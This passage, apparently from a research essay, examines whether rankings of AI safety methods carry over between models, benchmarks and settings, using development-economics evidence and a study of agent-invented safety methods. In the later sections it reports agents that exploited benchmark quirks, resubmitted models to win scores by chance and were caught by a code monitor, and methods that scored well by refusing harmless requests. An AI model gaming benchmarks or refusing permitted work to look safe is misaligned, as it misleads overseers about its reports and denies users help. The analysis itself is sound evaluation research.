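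This is a correlation, and the implementer's competence is only one possible cause. Vivalt told Wiblin and Harris that NGOs may start where they expect the largest benefits, so a government that expands the program then reaches people who need it less. Selective publication can also make small early studies look better than they are. *Generalisability*, by Collins, describes DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of trials of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, and by 1.4 in 126 trials by two government-style nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, rather than to the setting.

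An experiment in Kenya avoided these problems by choosing the implementer at random. The government wanted to hire teachers on short contracts, a cheap way to reduce class sizes that had worked in earlier trials. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, drew 192 schools, 24 from each of the country's eight provinces. They gave one contract teacher to each of 128 schools and left the other 64 as they were. The NGO World Vision ran the program in 64 of the 128 schools and the government ran it in the rest, with the same contracts and timetable.

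Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the NGO's schools, but the effect in the government's schools was indistinguishable from zero. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues point to politics and administration instead. The government was about to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Teachers in the government's half of the experiment seem to have stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their pay, and scores improved less where the delays were longer.

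This is a failure of sign transfer, because the program beat no treatment under one implementer but not the other. The experiment also provides rare evidence on ranking transfer. Bold and colleagues varied whether the school or district officials hired the teacher. Scores rose more with school hiring when the NGO ran the program, and more with district hiring when the government ran it. The ranking of the two methods reversed even though the country, year and contracts were the same. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the main result, since some of the groups contained only four schools, and Bold and colleagues warn about the lack of statistical power.

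Another part of their results held under both implementers. The largest gains, 0.4 standard deviations, came from paying teachers more and training parents' committees to oversee them. The government left these features out of the national program.

### Good evidence from the wrong place

Some economists conclude that results from elsewhere deserve hardly any special authority, however rigorous they are. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, call claims of external validity "logically incoherent" in most of development economics. Their argument starts from the ordinary, non-experimental estimates that exist for many countries. An economist may compare the test scores of pupils in small and large classes, for example. Because schools and parents don't assign pupils at random, the result mixes two things:

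ordinary estimate = causal effect + bias

Suppose the ordinary estimate of the effect of class size is 2 in one country and 10 in another, and a careful experiment in a third country finds a causal effect of 6. Anyone who applies the 6 to all three countries must believe that the ordinary estimate is biased by −4 in the first and +4 in the second. This assumes that class size has the same effect everywhere, while the way pupils end up in small classes differs. But the experimenters could also have measured the bias in the third country, and applying that bias everywhere would imply instead that biases are constant and effects differ. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

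Experiments on class size support their suspicion that the effects themselves differ between settings. In Tennessee, adding ten pupils to a class lowered scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In a Kenyan trial, the loss was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in an Indian one, scores rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. But two economists, Banerjee and He, had put smaller classes on a list of proven programs for the World Bank to expand, based on a study from Israel.

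Pritchett and Sandefur are right that a rigorous estimate loses its special status once someone applies it elsewhere, but "incoherent" is too strong. To learn from another setting, a person only has to assume that effects vary moderately, and the random-effects model shows what "moderately" means. Take a perfectly precise experiment in one setting and use its result as a prediction for another. Both settings differ from the average, each with variance τ², so the expected squared error is 2τ². A local estimate with negligible sampling error has a squared error equal to its squared bias. The local estimate is therefore the better guide when

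bias² < 2τ²

With τ at 5 points, a test on the target system could be wrong by up to 7 points and still be more accurate than a flawless test in another setting. A developer of a large model might do better with a rough comparison on that model, using too few questions and an imperfect judge, than with an excellent published comparison on a small one. Which is better in practice depends on the data. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) reports that, for policies on microcredit, migration and education, non-experimental estimates from the target location had smaller squared errors than experimental estimates from elsewhere.

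Pritchett and Sandefur call for far more experiments, carried out inside the organizations that run the programs. Vivalt similarly concludes that people who need certainty should pay for more local studies.

### Microcredit, where the results differed less than they seemed to

Rachael Meager's 2019 analysis of microcredit, "Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions", is the best evidence against this pessimism. Seven randomized trials in seven countries had tested whether access to small loans makes households better off, and economists disagreed about whether the results applied elsewhere. Meager used a Bayesian random-effects model to analyze the seven trials jointly and found that about 60% of the variation between their results was sampling error. The true effects differed only moderately, and the average effect on household businesses and consumption was small and possibly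 negligible.

In Vivalt's 2019 slides, sampling error accounts for only 9% of the variation across development programs, so Vivalt and Meager seem to disagree. This is partly due to the weakness of I² described above. Household profits vary so much that even large microcredit trials measure them imprecisely, and sampling error therefore makes up a large share of whatever variation there is. A share of 60% shows that simple comparisons exaggerated the differences between countries, but it doesn't show by itself that the differences were small, so Meager's estimates of the effects matter more.

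The slides also list microfinance among the programs whose effects are hardest to sign, with predictions of the sign correct only slightly more than 50% of the time for most outcomes. This is compatible with Meager's result. If the effect is close to zero everywhere, its sign is nearly unpredictable, but its size is easy to predict and a mistake about the sign matters little. The same is true of the difference between two safety methods that are almost equally good, so a developer needs to know τ in points as well as the chance of a reversal.

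### From τ to the chance of a reversal

A developer who has an estimate of τ can calculate how likely the order of two methods is to change. Suppose method A beats method B by 6 points in one setting, with a standard error of 2, and the true advantage varies between settings with a τ of 5. The calculation assumes that true advantages and sampling errors are normally distributed, that τ is known, and that the target is a random draw from the same population of settings as the tested one. It also uses a flat prior, which means the developer considered every average advantage equally likely before the test.

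The observed 6 points differ from the true advantage in the tested setting by a sampling error with variance 2² = 4. That true advantage differs from the average over all settings, μ, with variance 5² = 25. Under the flat prior, what the developer knows about μ is therefore

μ ~ N(6, 2² + 5²) = N(6, 29)

where N(6, 29) is a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 29. The target setting has its own departure from μ, which adds another 25:

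advantage in the target ~ N(6, 2² + 2×5²) = N(6, 54)

The standard deviation is √54, or 7.35. B is better in the target if the advantage is below zero, which is 6/7.35 = 0.82 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution has about 21% of its probability below that point, so the ranking reverses about one time in five.

A lead of three standard errors means the chance that B is better is about 0.1% in the setting that the researchers tested. The chance that B is better in the next setting is more than 100 times higher, so someone who looked only at the standard error would underestimate it.

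If the researchers test k settings instead of one, and A's lead averages 6 points, their errors partly cancel out. The variance for the target becomes

(σ² + τ²)/k + τ²

| Evidence for an average lead of 6 points | Variance for the target | Chance that B is better there |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, standard error 2 | 54 | 21% |
| One setting, no sampling error | 50 | 20% |
| Ten settings, standard error 2 in each | 27.9 | 13% |
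| Unlimited settings | 25 | 11.5% |

Unlimited data from one setting would lower the risk only from 21% to 20%, while testing nine more settings would lower it to 13%. A researcher with computing power for ten times as many runs would therefore gain more by testing different models and tasks than by repeating the same test. But no number of settings brings the risk below 11.5%, because the target still differs from the average. To go lower, the developer has to test the target or know which features of a setting favor A.

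With no other information, A is still the better choice by an expected 6 points. The risk of a reversal matters because reversals aren't always small. In the example with one tested setting, B leads by about 4 points on average when the order flips, so the defenders are only partly right here that mistakes mostly concern near-equal methods.

The assumptions mostly make the risk look smaller than it is. Under a flat prior, an average lead of 50 points is as plausible as one of 2, though most serious rivals are probably close. If the developer expected average leads to be distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of a reversal after the same test would be 33%. The risk is also higher than calculated if the developer picked A because it came first among many methods, since noise usually inflates the top result. And if the target lies outside the range of the tested settings,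 as a frontier model may, its departure from the average could be much larger than τ.

The most generous assumption is that τ is known. A single setting provides no information about τ, and even ten allow only a rough estimate. If the results from ten settings had a variance of 29, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 3 to almost 10. The chance of a reversal after ten settings could then be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, a range that includes 13%.

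### Which τ to use

The τ in this calculation has to describe the difference between the two methods. Vivalt's estimates describe the difference between a program and no program, so they are about sign transfer. If the effects of A and B each vary between settings, the variance of A's advantage over B is

τ²(A − B) = τ²(A) + τ²(B) − 2ρ·τ(A)·τ(B)

where ρ is the correlation between the two effects. Say that both effects have a τ of 5. If they tend to be large in the same settings, with a correlation of 0.8, much of the variation cancels out, and the τ of the advantage is only 3.2. The chance of a reversal after one test falls from 21% to 11%. If the effects are unrelated, the τ of the advantage is 7.1 and the chance rises to 28%. Two variants of DPO might well succeed and fail on the same models, because they learn from the same pairs of answers. DPO and a steering vector work in such different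 ways that their effects may have little to do with each other.

A developer can't borrow τ from development economics. The typical error reported in Vivalt's 2020 paper was 2.49 times the average effect, whereas τ in the invented example is less than the 6-point advantage. But there is no reason to expect Vivalt's ratio to hold in AI. Some causes of variation should be weaker there, since a company can run exactly the code that a method's inventors published, while a ministry can't copy the motivation of an NGO's staff. Other causes, such as the gap between the tested models and a frontier model, may be stronger.

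The closest figure from machine learning comes from Magnusson and colleagues, who used small models to rank pairs of datasets and got 80% of the pairs in the right order. That happens to be close to the 79% chance of the order holding in the example, but it is an average over pairs with large and small differences, so it can't be used as an estimate of τ. To estimate τ for two safety methods, researchers would need to run both many times in the same settings and publish every advantage with its standard error.

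## The case that transfer can be predicted from why a method works

A developer can judge whether a published ranking applies to a target system by asking what the winning method depends on and checking whether the system has it. Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster (2017) describe how to do this for social programs in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review. They draw on their experience at J-PAL, an MIT research center whose members run randomized trials and advise governments on the results.

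### A Kenyan program in Rwanda

In 2013, Rwanda's president asked J-PAL which results from other African countries could guide policy at home. In one Kenyan program that seemed promising, eighth-graders watched a ten-minute video and saw statistics showing that older men were more likely to have HIV. Over the next 12 months, the number of girls who became pregnant by an older man fell by more than 60%.

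Bates and Glennerster ask four questions to judge whether such a result will carry over to a new place. What is the theory behind the program, step by step? Do local conditions fit the theory? How strong is the evidence that people in general behave as the theory requires? Can someone carry out the program well in the new place?

In theory, the Kenyan program works only where girls often have relationships with older men, older men have more HIV, and girls don't know it. Public data suggested that the first two conditions held in Rwanda. J-PAL's African office and a Rwandan health agency then surveyed students for two weeks and found that most girls already knew older men were riskier. The students also greatly overestimated the danger from men of any age. 42% of them thought that more than 20% of men in their twenties had HIV, but the actual rate among Rwandan men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%,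 compared with 28% in the Kenyan district. Telling girls the actual rates might therefore have made them less careful, and J-PAL advised Rwanda to look for another approach.

Bates and Glennerster acknowledge that the prediction may have been wrong, since nobody ran the program in Rwanda. But the check was quick and needed no experiment.

Asking why a method works can also turn up more evidence. In rural India, a nonprofit ran regular vaccination camps and, at some of them, gave parents a kilogram of lentils per visit and a set of metal plates when a child finished the schedule. Around the camps with incentives, 39% of children completed their vaccinations, compared with 6% in communities without camps. This was the only rigorous trial of such incentives, but more than half a dozen trials in five countries had found that small price cuts sharply raise demand for preventive health products,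 which supports the same theory. The theory also indicates which similarities between places matter. Incentives should help where most children get a first vaccine but few finish the schedule, and J-PAL found that pattern in Sierra Leone, Karachi and the Indian state of Haryana.

### Glennerster and Vivalt

According to Wiblin's forum post, Glennerster thinks generalizability is a much smaller problem than Vivalt does and isn't convinced by how Vivalt measured it. In the comments, Vivalt accepted part of Bates and Glennerster's argument, agreeing that people pay too much attention to location and that programs built on theory should have more predictable results. But Vivalt wrote that small details of implementation might often "wash out" the benefit of knowing the mechanism, though there was no convincing evidence for this yet.

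The contract teachers in Kenya illustrate Vivalt's worry. Teachers may well work harder when their jobs depend on it, but the government's teachers seem to have stopped believing that their jobs did. Bates and Glennerster would put this under their fourth question. They argue that if Sierra Leone can't hand out food as an incentive, only the implementation has failed, and the finding about parents still generalizes. That is a fair conclusion about parents, but the children would still be unvaccinated. Likewise, a developer choosing a safety method needs every step to work on the target system, including the implementation.

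### Reweighting by the target's characteristics

The economics paper *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) restates four assumptions from Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005) that must hold for a result to carry over to a new setting. To apply them to safety methods, let each unit be a request to a model. T is 1 if the model was treated with method A and 0 if it was treated with method B. Y(1) and Y(0) are the scores the request would get under A and B. X lists the request's measured characteristics, and D is 1 in the tested setting and 0 in the target setting.

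1. Unconfoundedness, T ⊥ (Y(1), Y(0)) | X. Among requests with the same X, the choice of method is unrelated to how the request would score under either.
2. Overlap, 0 < Pr(T = 1 | X = x) < 1. Researchers tried both methods on every kind of request.
3. External unconfoundedness, D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X. Among requests with the same X, A's advantage over B does not depend on whether the request comes from the test or the target.
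4. External overlap, 0 < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1. Every kind of request in the target also appears in the test.

The first two are easy to satisfy in AI, because researchers can send every request to both treated models. The third is weaker than it looks, because it allows every score to be lower in the target as long as the difference between the methods stays the same for each kind of request.

Under these assumptions, the average advantage of A in the target is

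E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 0] = E[ E[Y | T = 1, D = 1, X] − E[Y | T = 0, D = 1, X] | D = 0 ]

To calculate it, a researcher sorts the test requests into groups by X, subtracts B's mean score from A's within each group, and averages the differences, weighting each by its group's share of the target.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Some harmful requests state their purpose openly, and others hide it, for instance inside a story.

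| Kind of request | Failures with A | Failures with B | Share of test | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 8% | 90% | 50% |
| Disguised | 40% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

On the test as a whole, A fails on 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8% of requests and B on 9.2%, so a leaderboard would put A first. With the target's shares, A fails on 21% and B on 14%, because the target has more of the disguised requests that A handles badly. The developer can choose between them without knowing the exact share. A's failure rate is 6 points lower than B's on plain requests and 20 points higher on disguised ones, so B is better whenever more than 6/26, or about 23%, of requests are disguised.

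Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose each method had faced its own random sample of 900 plain and 100 disguised requests. The standard error of the difference between methods would be about 1.1 points using the test's shares and 3.2 points using the target's, because the 100 disguised requests would then get half the weight. If the test had contained no disguised requests, external overlap would fail and there would be no results on them to reweight.

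The harder problem is that the model itself may differ. A larger model might recognize most disguised requests without help, which would change both methods' failure rates within the group and violate the third assumption. For extrapolation between sites, that assumption requires people with the same characteristics to benefit equally at both, which Allcott considers rarely plausible. Testing one model, even on a million requests, covers only one model size, so researchers have to test many models to reweight by size or any other model feature.

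### Marking where two settings differ

Computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a more general approach, which they call transportability. The researcher draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. By leaving a variable unmarked, the researcher claims that its mechanism is the same in both. The researcher then applies a set of rules to determine whether the effect in the target setting can be computed from experiments in the tested setting and observations in the target.

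Where the mark goes determines what the developer has to measure. If the settings differ only in their mix of requests, the rules lead back to the reweighting formula. Suppose instead that safety training works in two steps: it makes a model more likely to recognize a request as harmful, and recognition leads to refusal. If only the recognition step differs, the developer can treat the target model, measure how often it recognizes harm, and take the second step from the small model:

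refusal rate in target = Σ over r of Pr(refuse | treated, r) in test × Pr(r | treated) in target

where r is whether the model recognizes the harm. Say that the treated small model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it recognizes and 10% of the others. If the treated large model recognizes 90% of them, the prediction is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5%. This requires that no hidden factor affects both recognition and refusal. If the refusal step might also differ, there is no formula and the developer has to test refusal on the target.

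Researchers can use Pearl and Bareinboim's rules to work out what follows from a diagram, but not to check whether the diagram is right. Someone who forgets to mark a difference in the diagram will get a precise but wrong answer.

### How much moderators explain

A moderator is a measurable feature of a setting that changes how well a method works. Smith (2022), in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, calls variation that researchers can attribute to moderators "systematic" and the rest "idiosyncratic". The boundary depends on what researchers have measured, so better data can reclassify idiosyncratic variation as systematic. Smith distinguishes moderators from mediators, which are intermediate outcomes of the treatment, such as recognizing harm in the example above.

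Some moderators are obvious. In the interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Vivalt said that a program can probably raise school enrollment more easily from 75% than from 99%. Results of health programs varied especially widely in Vivalt's data, but much less after controlling for how common the disease was. The remaining unexplained variation limits how accurately anyone can extrapolate.

In the 2019 slides, Vivalt re-estimated τ², the variance of true effects between settings, for ten combinations of program and outcome, each time after accounting for the one study characteristic that best fitted the results. The median reduction was about 9%. For conditional cash payments and enrollment, which had 36 studies, τ² fell by about 20%. It fell by about 70% for deworming's effects on weight and on weight-for-height, but these had only nine and five studies. It rose slightly in two of the ten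 cases. Vivalt concludes in the slides that generalizability is "modestly improved", but describes heterogeneity as "appreciably reduced" in the abstract of the published article, Vivalt (2020).

A moderator that explains 70% of τ² would help a developer predict the better method much more than one that explains 9%. In the earlier example, method A led by an average of 6 points over unlimited settings, τ was 5, and the chance that B was better in the target was 11.5%. If the predicted lead in the target was still 6 points, that chance would fall to about 10% with a moderator that explained 9% of τ², and to about 1.4% with one that explained 70%.

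The spread of effects can still give a developer who knows few moderators a rough warning that results may not generalize. In a summary of the research, Vivalt reports a correlation of 0.54 between τ², the variance in true effects across studies, and the average standard deviation of the effects for each combination of program and outcome. The relationship is much noisier for a single study, so one test is a weak guide to how well its own result will generalize.

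### Groups that researchers should not predict

Most statistical models produce a prediction for every setting, even one unlike any of the others. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025), in *Generalizability with ignorance in mind*, let the researcher abstain. Their method divides the data into small groups by the characteristics of people and places and estimates the effect in each. It then assigns every group either to an "archetype", a set of groups whose effects help to predict one another, or to what they call the basin of ignorance. The assignment minimizes

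total prediction error in the archetypes + cost of abstaining × number of groups in the basin

after subtracting the part of the prediction error that comes from sampling. The cost of abstaining includes the cost of collecting more data. If it is high, the researcher will accept rough predictions, and if it is low, the researcher will predict only where the groups agree closely.

Breza and colleagues applied this to a program against extreme poverty that other economists had tested in six countries. The program gave families a large asset, training, savings accounts and short-term cash. The effects were large for households that started with low consumption and few assets, and smaller for those with moderate consumption. The method put the richest households in the basin. When the researchers forced all households into one model, the estimated effects rose and fell with starting wealth in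 ways that are hard to explain. In simulations based on the same data, abstaining reduced prediction error by up to a factor of six compared with standard methods.

For safety methods, this would produce a partial ranking. Researchers might report that method A beats method B on models that already refuse most plain requests, and decline to rank the two on models that don't. This approach can't identify every gap, because it assumes that the target shares basic characteristics with some of the tested settings, which may not be true of a frontier model.

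### Candidate moderators for safety methods

Of the factors that can change a ranking, the easiest to measure is the untreated failure rate, which is how often the system fails without any safety method. Suppose method A removes 60% of failures. Method B removes 80% but also makes the model needlessly refuse 2% of all requests, and those refusals count as failures. If the untreated rate is f, A leaves a failure rate of 0.4f and B leaves 0.2f plus 2 percentage points. On a small model that fails 30% of the time, B is better, with a failure rate of 8% compared with 12% for A. On a larger model that fails 5% of the time, A is better, with 2% compared with 3% for B. The order changes at an untreated rate of 10%, so a developer who knows how both methods work can predict the reversal by testing the untreated model.

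Choosing the right unit removes some of this variation. Allcott studied 111 trials in which electric utilities mailed households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbors'. Relative to the average effect, savings varied 57% more between trials when measured in units of electricity than when measured as a percentage of normal use. Chen and colleagues' measure, the share of headroom closed, adjusts safety scores in a similar way.

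A model's skill at the task matters for methods that rely on its own judgment. Burns and colleagues' confidence term, which favors a student's own predictions over its supervisor's labels, did slightly worse than simply imitating those labels on small students but much better on GPT-4. One likely reason is that a student's confidence is useful only if the student is right where the supervisor is wrong. If so, the developer should measure how much more the student knows than the supervisor, and could expect the term to fail on even a large model if it is bad at the task.

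Some methods can only work if the behavior they target exists in the model. A steering vector against deception needs a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to deception, and a small model may have none. If such a model never deceives anyone, tests on it are uninformative because every method will get a perfect score. The untreated failure rate can't distinguish a model that is unable to deceive from one that is able but rarely does, but a researcher can check by instructing the model to deceive and seeing how well it does. Researchers can also train a behavior into a small model, as Oozeer and others did with their backdoor, but the trained behavior may work differently from one that arises naturally in a larger model.

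For robots, the tightness of the safety constraint might predict whether a ranking transfers. Suppose a method limits falls to two per hour by applying a penalty that grows while the robot exceeds the limit. A four-legged robot that would fall once an hour without the constraint never reaches the limit, so the penalty stays at zero and doesn't affect what the robot learns. A two-legged robot that would fall 20 times an hour has to avoid 90% of its falls, and the penalty may grow so large that the robot learns to stand still. A rival method that overrides the motors only when the robot is about to tip could then do better. Dividing the limit by the fall rate without the constraint gives a measure of tightness, which is 2 for the four-legged robot and 0.1 for the two-legged one. If tightness is what matters, a ranking should carry over between bodies with the same ratio, even if their limits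 are different.

### Explanations after the fact

Researchers can nearly always think of a reason why a method worked in one place and failed in another. Vivalt, speaking to Wiblin, was skeptical of most such explanations because people construct them "after the fact". The explanation above of Burns and colleagues' result has this weakness, because the reversal it explains was already known.

Smith finds the same habit throughout program evaluation, where researchers often examine whichever subgroups their dataset happens to contain. When results differ between sites, they casually credit better managers because they have too few sites to check. Early studies of American job training found larger benefits for women than for men. Later studies looked for the same difference for decades, but Smith knows of hardly any serious attempt to explain it. Smith recommends working out beforehand which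 differences a theory predicts and then looking for them, but only a few studies do this.

With few settings, a useless moderator can seem to predict results well by chance. Suppose a researcher compares two methods on five models and records 20 features of each model, such as its size, number of layers and amount of training data. Even if all 20 features were random numbers, the best one would typically explain about 82% of the variation in one method's advantage over the other. With 30 models, it would explain about 15%. Vivalt's largest reductions came from the combinations with nine and five studies, and Vivalt had chosen each moderator for its fit. Those reductions therefore probably overstate how much the same moderators would explain in new trials.

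Smith recommends treating a moderator as exploratory until it appears again in a separate study. This is easier in AI than in economics, and AI researchers can often change the moderator themselves. An economist cannot give a district more worms to see whether deworming then works better. But a robotics researcher can tighten the limit on falls while keeping the robot the same, and a language-model researcher can raise the untreated failure rate by adding harmful examples to the training data. If the order of two methods then changes where the theory predicts, the result supports the explanation, because the prediction could have been wrong.

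This doesn't help with moderators that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers have long tried to explain why some teachers raise test scores more than others, and Smith reports that experience is almost the only recorded characteristic that explains much. Yet school principals' opinions of their teachers correlate with the gains in test scores, so principals must notice something that the datasets leave out. Allcott had detailed data on more than 500,000 households in the first ten energy trials and adjusted for their characteristics, but the predictions for later trials were still too optimistic. A developer who has found a good moderator therefore still needs to estimate the remaining τ, and should be more cautious about a narrow predicted lead than a wide one.

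## Evidence across tasks and benchmarks

Known moderators explain only part of the variation between settings, so a developer also needs to know how often rankings hold in practice. The test is the easiest part of a setting to vary, because researchers can apply a safety method to a model once and then run many benchmarks on it. To compare methods on a larger model or another robot, they have to apply each method again.

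In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues scored far more safety methods than anyone else discussed here. They used several benchmarks for each failure, so their results help show how well a method's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another.

### 1,601 methods for ten failures

Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent the methods. For each of the ten failures, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five wrote down a training method and the reasoning behind it, used the method to train a small model, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The results went onto a leaderboard that all five could see. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this. The agents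 proposed 1,601 methods in total.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of their scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. Closing 40% of the gap on all three gives a geometric mean of 40%, while closing 90%, 29% and 1% gives about 14%, even though the ordinary average is the same. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets a total of zero, so an agent couldn't reach the top of the leaderboard by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

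A model can also look safe because training has damaged it. Chen and colleagues used what they call a capability gate, which disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A drop counted as clear only if the treated model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untreated model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, the gate missed most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, reports that all ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A stricter gate might have produced different winners.

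### Winners on tests the agents never saw

Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark for each failure. Some resembled the benchmarks the agents were working on, such as the one for power seeking, which consisted of new games from a collection that the agents' benchmarks also drew on. Others differed more, such as the one for prompt injection (when a model obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is reading), which had the model use software tools.

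The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untreated model on all ten held-out benchmarks. If the methods had no effect on new tests, this would happen by luck only about once in a thousand times. The size of the improvement is less certain. The AI company Anthropic reports in a summary of the study that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Those figures come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve on, and each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates the figures somewhat.

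Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model generates a scenario and exchanges messages with the model under test for one, three or five turns, and a judge then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. For each failure, they audited whichever of the leading methods had the highest held-out score. That method did better than no treatment for almost every failure and conversation length, and the same was true on larger models.

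These results are evidence of sign transfer between tests of the same failure. They don't show whether the best method against deception is also the best against sycophancy, because each failure had its own set of methods. Against sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. The best technique may depend on the failure, but Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to whichever technique dominated the literature on each one. The models also differed between failures, which makes the techniques harder to compare.

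### Choosing a method on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by having a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model had become less safe on one of them. The arithmetic mean of the three figures is 20%, but the method would have scored zero under the usual rule.

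The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Three teams of eight agents, each team with its own benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom for the HarmBench team, 24.2% for the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% for the StrongREJECT team. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three measures that nobody had used to select it: the other two teams' benchmarks and the share of harmless requests that the model still answered. For every team, the mean change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time, one score rose and two fell, so the model must have become less safe on at least one of the two unseen jailbreak benchmarks.

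Using more benchmarks helps because a method's interactions with particular benchmarks partly cancel out. Let G be the variance of the method averages and V the variance of the interactions. Suppose a researcher picks the method with the highest mean score over k benchmarks, and ignore measurement error. If averages and interactions are normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that should remain on a new benchmark is

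G / (G + V/k)

When G and V are equal, a method chosen on one benchmark keeps half of its lead, and a method chosen on four keeps 80%. The agents' winning methods kept much less than half. One likely reason is that the agents kept changing their methods to raise a single score, rather than choosing from a fixed list, and they could raise it by exploiting peculiarities of the benchmark.

### When refusing more looks like safety

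A method can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by making the model refuse almost everything. Chen and colleagues therefore used a second gate to reject methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this gate had closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without the gate, the rejected methods would have taken the top places on both leaderboards. Under the worst of them, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

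Needless refusal can also make a ranking look more general than it is. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model against ten kinds of harm at once and scored 340 attempts with Petri. The attempt with the highest overall score beat the best permitted one on nine of the ten harms, but it failed the gate because it refused more harmless requests. It gained 58% of the headroom on self-harm, compared with 13% for the best permitted attempt, and 88% on harassment, compared with 33%. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the best attempt that failed only because of needless refusals also beat the best permitted one on nine of the ten harms.

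The order of these pairs hardly changes from one harm to another, probably because being readier to refuse helps with nearly all of them. Someone who tested only for harm would conclude that the rejected method was better in general, but that also depends on how much it refuses needlessly. On the smaller model, the rejected attempt scored low for needless refusal, averaging 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.01 for the untreated model. A developer who could tolerate that increase might reasonably prefer the rejected attempt.

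### The top half of the leaderboard

In the experiment most directly relevant to ranking transfer, Chen and colleagues compared the leaderboard with Petri audits. For deception and prompt injection, they took four methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits on each.

| Place on the leaderboard | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
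| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the two orders are identical, so the Kendall rank correlation is 1. For deception, they agree on five of the six pairs of methods, and the correlation is 0.67. This is weak evidence because there are only four methods, and two unrelated orders would match at least as closely as the deception orders by chance one time in six.

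The rankings disagree on only one pair, the winner and the method at about the 54th percentile. Their audit scores were 5.65 ± 0.61 and 5.42 ± 0.64, a difference of about 0.2 ± 0.9. The winner could be anywhere from 0.7 points safer than the middling method to 1.1 points less safe, so this is a tie rather than a reversal.

These results support only a coarse ordering of methods. Moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle improved the audit score by 2.7 points for deception and 5.3 for prompt injection. Moving from the middle to the top made it 0.2 points worse for deception and 0.4 points better for prompt injection. Knowing that a method is in the top half therefore tells a developer most of what the leaderboard can predict about its audit score. Within that half, the developer could reasonably choose by cost or by how much of the model's general ability survives.

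For the lowest-ranked methods, even the direction of the effect can change between benchmarks and audits. The deception method at the 1st percentile had a slightly positive benchmark score, but under audit the model was significantly less safe than with no treatment.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether the audit score really stops improving among the top methods, because four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell. They offer three explanations for the plateau. The benchmarks may have a limit beyond which a better score doesn't predict behavior in open conversation. Models this small, trained for half an hour, may already be about as safe as they can get. Or the audit score may keep improving with the logarithm of the benchmark score, which would look flat on a linear axis. If the second explanation is right, the leading methods might get different audit scores on a larger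 model or with longer training, and small differences in leaderboard rank could matter.

Another of their experiments suggests that the leading methods aren't equally good. For two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, they repeated the search but allowed only unusual methods. On sycophancy, the new winner beat the original winner on the benchmarks but did worse under audit, where it was barely safer than the untreated model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the new winner was far safer under audit. Each search ran only once. Still, the top methods can differ greatly in ways that the benchmarks miss, so a developer should audit several before choosing.

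Random variation also affects the exact ranking of methods. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance. One such resubmission reached the top three.

Rankings of whole models show the same pattern. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 language models and recalculated the overall ranking with 10,000 different sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within tiers depended on the weights.

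### Steering methods across behaviors

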